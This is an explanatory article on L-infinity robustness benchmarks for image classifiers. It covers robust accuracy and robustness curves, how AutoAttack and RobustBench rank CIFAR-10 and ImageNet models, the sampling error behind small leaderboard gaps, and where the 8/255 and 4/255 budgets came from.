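# L-infinity robustness benchmarks for image classifiers and the differences their scores hide

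## What does robust accuracy at a fixed budget measure?

L-infinity robustness benchmarks rank image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still label correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to a small fixed amount, called the budget. The benchmarks exist because of adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Two models can have the same robust accuracy but differ considerably in how large a change it takes to make them mislabel each test image.

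A very small change to an image is often enough to change the label a classifier gives it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the textbook example, in which a network labels a photograph "Panda" but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to a person. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, with a perturbation the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

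### Budgets in pixel units

A digital colour image usually stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Classifiers commonly rescale these numbers to between 0 and 1, so one step becomes 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move each value up or down by up to 8 steps. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 250 anywhere from 242 to 255, since the result must still be a valid image. An attack on the rescaled values can also use a fraction of a step, such as 0.5/255, although Goodfellow and colleagues note that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255.

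The L-infinity norm reduces all these separate changes to one size, the largest change to any single value. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the size is max |δᵢ|. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes that this caps the change to each pixel but lets the attack alter all of them at once. The norm is a crude measure of size. A change to the top left pixel alone and an equal change across the whole picture have the same L-infinity norm, as *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out, though they don't look equally large to a person.

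Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each picture has 3,072 values, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 may shift every one of them by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale. ImageNet contains larger photographs, which benchmarks sort into 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet on its public leaderboard of the same name.

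Most models on such a leaderboard are adversarially trained, which means their developers attacked the images during training, usually at one chosen budget, and taught the model to label the attacked versions correctly. A standard classifier learns only from ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, weighting the model's errors on clean and attacked images equally. The model's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Those figures come from a quick attack that makes one perturbation per image, so they are weaker evidence of robustness than a modern robust accuracy, which is meant to cover every perturbation within the budget.

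On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, as of April 2026, the standard classifier labels 94.78% of clean images correctly, but 0.0% under attack at the benchmark budget of 8/255. The top-ranked model labels 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under the same budget.

### The distance behind the score

The minimal adversarial distance d(x) of a test image x is the size, in the L-infinity norm, of the smallest perturbation that makes a given classifier mislabel the image. If the classifier already mislabels the unperturbed image, d(x) is 0.

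Now fix a budget ε. The image counts as a success if the classifier labels it correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less. That is true exactly when the smallest harmful perturbation is larger than ε, which gives the definition that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write as a formula:

robust accuracy at ε = (number of test images with d(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test images)

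The inequality is strict, so an image at a distance of exactly 4/255 is a failure at a budget of 4/255.

The formula discards most of the information in the distances. It counts only whether each image's distance exceeds the budget, so an image that falls just short counts the same as one that falls far short. In a toy example, four models each label all ten of their test images correctly when there is no attack. The distances are in units of 1/255.

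| Model | Minimal distances of the ten images | Score at 4/255 | Score at 8/255 | Mean distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.2 |
| Q | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 70% | 0% | 5.4 |
| R | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| S | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100% | 50% | 13.5 |

A leaderboard at 8/255 would show P and Q tied at 0% and R and S tied at 50%, even though Q is more robust than P and S is more robust than R. Q's most fragile image is further from a wrong label than P's sturdiest. S's weaker five images fail at 7/255, just below the budget, compared with 1/255 for R's. Its stronger five hold out to 20/255, compared with 9/255 for R's. A leaderboard at 4/255 would separate both pairs.

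Q has a higher mean distance than R and a higher score at 4/255, but it scores 50 points lower at 8/255. Which of them is more robust depends on how large a perturbation matters. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, describe a similar pair. At some budget ε, one classifier makes no errors and the other gets half the points wrong. At 2ε, the first gets every point wrong while the second still gets half wrong. They also prove that, for any two disjoint sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier has fewer errors at every budget in the first set and the other has fewer at every budget in the second. The proof does not establish how often real models behave this way.

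### The whole curve

The natural remedy is to plot robust accuracy at every budget, which gives the robustness curve. Q's curve stays at 100% until the budget reaches 3/255, where it drops to 90%. It then drops to 70% at 4/255, 50% at 5/255, 30% at 6/255 and zero at 7/255. R's curve drops to 50% at 1/255 and stays there until it falls to zero at 9/255. A robustness curve never rises, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Its height at budget zero is the clean accuracy, and its height at the benchmark's budget is the benchmark score.

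Each drop in the curve happens at some image's minimal distance, and the depth of the drop is the share of images at that distance. The curve therefore contains the same information as the margin distribution, which is the distribution of minimal distances over the test set. For example, robust accuracy at 4/255 minus robust accuracy at 8/255 is the share of images whose minimal distance is above 4/255 and at most 8/255. That share is 70% for Q and zero for R. In medical statistics, the same kind of curve is called a survival curve and shows the share of patients still alive after each length of time. Here, perturbation size replaces time and the first wrong label replaces death.

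Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed plotting robustness this way in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. They plot error, where most benchmarks report accuracy, so their curves climb from the ordinary error rate towards 100%, and turning one upside down gives the version above. The practice spread slowly. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five used a handful of budgets, and only five examined the full range in any depth.

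### The area under the curve is the mean distance

The mean distances in the table have a simple relation to the curves, and the argument for it is short. Consider a test set with a single image. Its robustness curve has height 1 for every budget below d(x) and height 0 from d(x) onwards. That is a rectangle of height 1 and width d(x), so the area under it is d(x). The curve for a full test set is the average of these one-image curves, and the area under an average of curves is the average of their areas. Hence

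∫₀^∞ (robust accuracy at ε) dε = mean of d(x) over the test set

Q's curve provides a check. It has height 1 over a width of 3, then heights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 over a width of 1 each. The area under it is 3 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 5.4, which equals the mean of Q's ten distances.

The identity needs the whole curve, out to the budget where the last image fails. If measurement stops earlier, the area has a different meaning. *Restricted mean survival time*, a paper on clinical trials, explains that the area up to a cut-off equals patients' mean survival time when every time beyond the cut-off is counted as the cut-off itself. Applying a cut-off of 8/255 to S turns the five distances of 20 into 8s and lowers the mean from 13.5 to 7.5. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* describes the same limitation in medical follow-up, where the unrestricted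 mean can be estimated without extrapolating only if the survival curve reaches zero during the observed period. A few very robust images can therefore account for a large part of the mean, and an evaluation that stops at the benchmark budget will not measure their full distances.

The mean distance is also an older measure of robustness than the curve. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined the robustness of a two-class classifier as the average size of the smallest perturbation that flips its answer. They used Euclidean length instead of the L-infinity norm. They also measured the distance to a changed answer whether or not the original answer was right, a difference in definition that matters a lot for models that make mistakes on clean images.

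### Attacks only find upper bounds

The distances were given in the toy example, but nobody can compute them exactly for a real network at any useful scale. Croce and colleagues note that finding the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which roughly means that no efficient method is known. Evaluators instead run attacks, which search for a harmful perturbation. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image. If the attack fails, the image counts as correct, even though a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Measured distances are also upper bounds. Scionis and colleagues point out that the perturbation an attack returns is at least as large as the smallest one that exists, so the measured curve can lie above the true curve but never below it.

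A worked example in RobustBench's documentation shows the effect on a small scale. The same model had a robust accuracy of 58% under a first attack at 8/255 and 54% under a reduced version of AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks.

### Clean mistakes count as failures

The same documentation example shows another ingredient of the score. The model labelled 92% of the images correctly before any attack, which was 46 out of 50. The attack then broke 19 of those 46. That left 27 correct images, and 27 out of 50 is 54%. The four images that the model had got wrong from the start stayed in the denominator. An image with d(x) = 0 fails at a budget of 8/255, at 1/255 and at every other budget, which means that the score is a product of two quantities:

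robust accuracy = clean accuracy × share of the correctly labelled images that stay correct under attack

A model can reach a given score through either factor. Suppose R misclassified its five fragile images even without an attack, so that their distances were 0 instead of 1. Its score at 8/255 would still be 50%, but its clean accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%, and the share of correctly classified images it loses to the attack would fall from half to none.

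Real models differ in this way too. The 47th and 48th entries on the RobustBench leaderboard both have a best known robust accuracy of 57.14%, but their clean accuracies are 85.29% and 88.98%. The first model therefore keeps 67.0% of its correct classifications under attack (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy), and the second keeps 64.2%. The difference is much larger at ranks 92 and 93, although the two robust accuracies are only 3.29 points apart. One of these models has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%, so it keeps 73% of its correct classifications. The other falls from 92.80% to 29.35% and keeps 32%.

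Some researchers prefer to take the clean mistakes out. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats an adversarial example as meaningful only if the classifier got the original image right. Göpfert and colleagues define a "margin curve" next to their robustness curve, which counts how often a perturbation can change the classifier's answer and pays no attention to the correct label. The trouble with dropping the label altogether is that it rewards stubbornness. Fawzi and colleagues mention the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to everything. No perturbation can ever change its answer, so by the margin curve it is perfectly robust. Under the benchmark's definition, a classifier that calls every CIFAR-10 image a cat scores 10% at every budget, since a tenth of the test images are cats, and that seems the more sensible verdict.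 (It also breaks the mean as a summary: the cat images have no minimal distance at all, and the area under the curve is infinite.)

High clean accuracy does not imply large distances. Fawzi and colleagues construct a task in which each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. A classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right. But shifting every pixel by a removes the difference it relies on, so every image has an L-infinity distance of a. The robustness curve therefore starts at 100% and drops to zero at a budget of a, which can be arbitrarily small.

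Counting clean mistakes as failures is therefore defensible, but they make up a larger share of the failures than a reader might expect. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged the leaderboard's entries and kept clean and robust accuracy separate because the trade-off between them has two dimensions. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, so about a quarter of the 46.6% of images that count as failures were misclassified before any attack. The 30 ImageNet models at 4/255 average 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy, so half of their failures were misclassified before any attack.

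## How do benchmarks turn it into a ranking?

A leaderboard needs scores that other people can reproduce. Since evaluators can only estimate robust accuracy, two teams that use different attacks will usually get different numbers. Benchmarks therefore run the same set of attacks on every model.

### Why nobody computes the exact score

Proving that a classifier is robust on one CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 requires showing that no altered version within the budget is misclassified. Each of the image's 3,072 values can stay the same or move up to eight whole-number steps in either direction, which gives up to 17 settings per value. That allows up to 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. The problem is NP-hard, and Croce and colleagues note that existing exact methods cannot handle large networks.

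Certified methods prove, for some images, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. The two bounds are occasionally close. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under attack, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.4 points. But its developers trained it to be verifiable, and it mislabels more than half of the clean images. Croce and colleagues say the lower bounds are often far too low for models whose training did not involve certification, so their benchmark relies on attacks alone.

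A model can therefore rise in the ranking either by becoming more robust or by becoming harder to attack, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

### How an attack searches

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes that the attacker knows the whole model, and it looks for a perturbation that increases the model's loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. It then computes the gradient, which tells it for every pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It moves each value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the allowed range, and repeats. In symbols, one round is

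xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

where L is the loss, η is the step size and P is the pulling back, or projection. With a budget of 8 and a step of 3, a pixel value of 120 that the gradient keeps pushing upwards goes to 123, then 126, then 128, where the projection holds it.

PGD can fail badly, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. When p is extremely close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. This failure is an example of gradient masking, a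 property that makes attacks fail without making adversarial examples rarer or farther from the original images.

One of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested had 81.30% clean accuracy and 79.67% accuracy under an attack that used cross-entropy loss. An attack with a different loss reduced its accuracy to 41.16%. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective.

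### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** This is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and it then resumes from the best point so far.
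- **APGD with the DLR loss.** DLR stands for difference of logits ratio, and logits are the model's raw output scores. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB.** This is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. It also aims at nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack.** This one never uses gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model per image.

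The rescaling trick doesn't affect the DLR loss. In its basic form, the loss is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong-class score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with the sign reversed. If the correct class scores 10, the runner-up 8 and the third class 4, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = −1/3. If a developer multiplies every score by 1,000, the loss is still −1/3.

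RobustBench runs the four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. In the documentation example with 50 images, 27 survived APGD with cross-entropy. APGD with the DLR loss then broke one more, lowering the score from 54% to 52%. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, so skipping images that are already broken saves time without making the test easier. Even so, Croce and colleagues report that evaluating a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of about 63% took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor.

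Croce and Hein wanted more than one attack, and their results for five CIFAR-10 models show why. Each individual attack's column gives robust accuracy when that attack runs alone. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except for k-winners-take-all, where it is 0.031 (about 7.9/255).

| Training method | Clean | Original claim | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
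| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Basic PGD adversarial training (2018) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

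On the first two models, the gradient-based attacks give similar scores. On the k-winners-take-all model, FAB breaks no images, while Square Attack breaks most of them. The bilateral model scores about two points lower under all four attacks combined than under the strongest single attack, because different attacks break different images.

### How far the earlier claims fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose output involves no randomness, most of them from papers at leading conferences. The robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. The exception differed from its published figure by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an evaluation that took much more computation, with 180 restarts of PGD.

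The typical exaggeration was fairly small, with a median drop of 4 points among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. Sixteen models lost less than 6 points, if any, but the other nine lost between 11.5 and 40, enough to make a ranking based on published claims unreliable. The two highest claims were 68.7% for adversarial interpolation and 66.9% for a second bilateral model. Under AutoAttack, their scores fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, both well below the score of basic adversarial training from 2018.

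### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard for AutoAttack. It has separate leaderboards for L-infinity perturbations, for perturbations measured by Euclidean length, and for common corruptions such as fog. The L-infinity leaderboards cover CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Both CIFAR leaderboards use the same L-infinity budget, and each uses all 10,000 test images from its dataset. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, too many for such a slow evaluation, so Croce and colleagues chose 5,000 at random and use the same ones for every model.

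To get a model on the leaderboard, developers must have a public paper and share the trained model with the maintainers, who run the evaluation themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model they don't have, but they mark its score as unverified.

Croce and colleagues also exclude three kinds of model, because standard attacks tend to fail on them whether or not they are robust:

- Models whose gradients are zero, for instance because they first round the input to a few levels. Gradient-based attacks get no information from them.
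- Models with random components. Their answer to the same image can change from run to run, which makes the gradients noisy and even changes what robust accuracy means.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before labelling it. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues say that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They admit that the exclusions could discourage useful research and that randomness in particular can sometimes help, and they say they will drop the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for these models. Given what happened to the published claims, a narrower leaderboard with trustworthy numbers seems the better choice.

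### When AutoAttack is not enough

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model follows the rules. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, lowered the score by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. That should not happen if the gradients are informative. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts, the model's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points, and the leaderboard flags the entry as potentially unreliable.

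The maintainers also invite outsiders to submit stronger evaluations. The board shows each model's AutoAttack score and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation. It ranks models by this lowest figure, which matters most for models that add a component to someone else's network. There are four clear cases, three on the CIFAR-10 board and one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board. MeanSparse is an operator that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, and a neural ODE block is a layer based on a differential equation.

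| Added component | AutoAttack alone | Best known | Original network, best known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 |

Every one of these modified networks scored higher than its original under AutoAttack alone, but lower under the stronger evaluation. For MeanSparse, the evaluators replaced the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For the neural ODE, they reused perturbations made against the original network. The board's 0.2-point warning appears on the neural ODE but on none of the MeanSparse entries.

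The choice of column changes which model ranks first. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and so names the first MeanSparse model, at 75.28%, as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but that model is second on the official leaderboard.

### The current leaders

As of July 2026, these are the top five on each board, by best known robust accuracy.

| Rank | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean | Robust | ImageNet at 4/255 | Clean | Robust |
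| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | Swin-L (MIMIR) | 78.62 | 59.68 |
| 2 | WideResNet-94-16 + MeanSparse | 93.60 | 73.10 | Swin-L | 78.92 | 59.56 |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11 | 71.59 | Swin-L + MeanSparse | 78.80 | 58.92 |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | ConvNeXtV2-L + Swin-L | 81.48 | 58.50 |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02 | 58.48 |

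The CIFAR-10 leader is a large convolutional network from 2024, whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. The best entry from 2021 scores 66.56% and now ranks eleventh. Swin-L, which dominates the ImageNet leaderboard, is a transformer. MIMIR is a training method in which the network reconstructs partly hidden images.

Papers have reported more robust models than either board's leader. The boards list only models that someone has submitted, and Bunzel's count of 98 robust CIFAR-10 models includes nothing published after 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a transformer with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would put it first. The gap is much larger on ImageNet, where *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues,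 2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11 points above the board's leader. That model has a billion parameters and was trained on a dataset of more than a billion images. Wang, Li and colleagues followed RobustBench in testing on 5,000 images.

### How much a small gap means

The test images are a sample of the pictures a classifier might face, so every score has sampling error. If the true robust accuracy is p and the test uses n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% on 10,000 images, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0046, so the 95% interval is about ±0.9 percentage points (1.96 standard errors). For a score near 60% on the 5,000 ImageNet images, it is about ±1.4 points.

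Randomness in the attacks adds almost no uncertainty to the score. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on a model with 62.82% robust accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.016 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the standard error from sampling the test images.

Among the top 50 entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the median gap between one entry and the next is 0.23 points, or 23 images, and only five of the 49 gaps exceed 0.9 points. Ranks 38 to 50 are all within one point of each other.

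Those gaps may still be meaningful, because all the models are tested on the same images. An easy sample raises every score, and images that two models both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. If only one of the two models is right on a share D of the images, the standard error of the difference is about √(D/n).

The top two CIFAR-10 models are 0.61 points apart. If they disagree on 6% of the images, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±0.5 points, and the first model is probably better. At 12%, the interval is about ±0.7 points, and the gap could be chance. The cutoff is just under 10%. For comparison, two models at 70% whose failures were independent would disagree on 42% of the images. The leaderboard does not list results image by image, but both models are in RobustBench's public library, so anyone with enough computing time could run them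 and count the disagreements.

Researchers often test on a subset of a benchmark's images to save computing time, which can shift the scores. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives AutoAttack scores for two of the ImageNet board's models on a random sample of 1,000 images. Swin-L scored 62.3%, compared with 59.56% on the board's 5,000 images, and ConvNeXt-L scored 60.1%, compared with 58.48%. Both differences are within the 95% interval for 1,000 images, which is about 3 points either way. Because both scores rose, the gap between the models changed by only 1.1 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images and reports scores about half a point above the leaderboard's.

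The top two ImageNet entries are best treated as a tie. They differ by 0.12 points, or six images out of 5,000. Croce and colleagues found that changing the software version alone could shift a model's clean accuracy on those images by up to 0.16 points, so they fixed the versions.

### The case for a standard test

RobustBench argues that the field had produced more than 3,000 papers without making clear which defences worked. The most trustworthy check on a defence is an adaptive attack, which a researcher designs for that specific defence. RobustBench calls such attacks very useful but notes that they take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardised. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on evaluations from the community and received too few. RobustBench claims that a standard test is accurate for most models if the benchmark restricts which models it accepts and adds adaptive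 attacks where needed.

The scores are comparable, with small exceptions. For example, seven CIFAR-10 entries are marked as using a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255.

Decent evidence also suggests that the scores are hard to inflate. Outside evaluations have lowered the scores of 16 of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries, 12 by less than 0.4 points and the other four by between 2 and 11 points. That is a much better record than published claims had in 2020, but it probably makes AutoAttack look more reliable than it is, since some entries may never have faced an attack designed for them. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack, and researchers have largely followed that advice. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report AutoAttack scores at the benchmark's budgets, so readers can compare their models with the leaderboard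 even though the models don't appear on it.

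## Why are the budgets 8/255 and 4/255?

Both budgets are conventions. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 goes back to a 2017 paper that gave no reason for the number. Researchers seem to have settled on 4/255 for ImageNet partly because they could not train models to resist much larger perturbations. The usual justification for both budgets fits many other numbers equally well.

### Where the numbers came from

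In the earliest argument for an L-infinity budget, Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of the image file, which gives a budget of about 1/255. Their experiments on MNIST used a much larger budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64/255. They argued that this was acceptable because each pixel of a handwritten digit is essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

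Other early papers appealed to what people can see. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the budget in Goodfellow's attack as small enough to be undetectable. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tried ImageNet budgets from 2/255 to 128/255, then used only those up to 16/255 because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also used budgets up to 16/255. It drew a new budget at random for each training image because networks trained at a single budget had become robust only at that budget.

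The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), whose paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* established PGD adversarial training. They used 0.3 on MNIST. They say that the allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity between images, but they don't explain why they chose 8/255 rather than 6/255 or 12/255. They argue only for an upper limit, because an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. Their networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they ran. Anyone who wanted to compare a new defence with those results had good reason to use the same budgets.

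The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, but it is easier to defend against than its size suggests. A black pixel at 0 can only rise to 0.3, and a white pixel at 1 can only fall to 0.7, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, undoes most of the attack. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that the leading L-infinity defence did little better than such rounding. The same method doesn't work for natural photographs because they contain many intermediate shades.

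On ImageNet, researchers reduced the budget from 16/255 to 4/255. They tested several early defences at 16/255 only against targeted attacks, in which the attacker must produce one particular wrong label out of a thousand. Even against these attacks, one early benchmark model was only 3.1% accurate, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). The same paper says researchers typically use smaller budgets for untargeted attacks because these attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, are harder to resist. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) states that no ImageNet model could withstand untargeted attacks on individual images at 10/255.

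*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows how much the choice of budget mattered. Three training methods scored between 38.9% and 47.0% on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, but between 6.1% and 7.5% at 16/255, which the paper suggests is too large. Later papers adopted 4/255 because earlier ones had used it. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) took it from the settings of *Adversarial Training for Free!*, and *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) justifies it as common practice.

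Choosing a budget that models can partly withstand is reasonable, because a test can't rank models that all fail it. But 4/255 then reflects the training methods of 2019 more than any property of photographs.

### What the official rationale allows

RobustBench took its budgets from this literature. Croce and colleagues say the budgets are chosen so that no change within them alters the true label of an ordinary image. Without a condition like this, an attack could turn a picture of a cat into one that everyone would call a dog, and the benchmark would count the answer "dog" as an error.

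The condition doesn't determine a specific budget. Risse and colleagues note that a few thresholds have become standard for each dataset, and that they know of no reasons given for them. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a rigorous justification, found none, and suspect that the choices are purely empirical. They point out that RobustBench's rationale could support other values.

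If no change of up to 8/255 alters the true label, then no change of up to 4/255 or 2/255 does either. This condition therefore sets an upper limit on the budget but doesn't determine which smaller value to use. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) puts a practical lower limit at half the step between adjacent 8-bit pixel values, since 8-bit storage erases anything smaller. One could argue for using the upper limit itself, as the most demanding test that is still fair, but that requires knowing what the limit is.

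### Setting the scale by the data

Risse and colleagues propose using the dataset to find an upper limit on the budget. For each image, they measure the distance to the nearest image of a different class, which they call the inter-class distance. A budget that large is certainly too big, because a change of that size can turn one real image into another that deserves a different label. The table shows the smallest inter-class distances they found after removing duplicates and corrupted images. The last column shows half of each distance, a stricter limit that follows from the same data.

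| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes (0 to 1) | In steps of 1/255 | Half of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.88 | 224 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 92 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 69 | 34 |
| Tiny ImageNet (64-pixel photographs) | 0.27 | 69 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 18 | 9 |

No classifier can be robust on two images with different labels at a budget of half the distance between them, because the image midway between them is within the budget of both and can get only one label. For example, if a cat image and a dog image are 0.27 apart, any classifier must fail on at least one of them at a budget of 0.135, or about 34/255.

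By this standard, 8/255 is about a quarter of the limit on CIFAR-10, but it would be almost at the limit on the traffic signs. Risse and colleagues make the same comparison with a larger budget, 0.3, which seems reasonable for MNIST but is impossible for the signs. They seem right that a budget means little until someone relates it to the data.

The data do not explain why ImageNet's budget is half of CIFAR-10's, though. Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, has the same smallest distance as CIFAR-10. (Full-size ImageNet could differ.)

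The measure also gives only a very loose upper bound on the budget. An attacker can make an image unrecognizable long before it matches another image in the dataset. On MNIST, a budget of 0.5 can turn every digit uniformly grey, yet the smallest distance between classes is 0.88. That distance also depends on the size of the dataset, since adding images can reduce it but never increase it. Inter-class distances can show that a budget is too large, but not that a smaller one preserves the true label.

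### Do people still see the original label?

A more direct test is to show people the attacked images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this on a small scale in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used their own model, the WideResNet-94-16 that leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. It misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255, including 632 that it gets wrong without any attack.

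Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 chose one of the ten classes for each of the 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the clean versions. On the attacked images, the people were right about 64% of the time and GPT-4 44%. If people got all of the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

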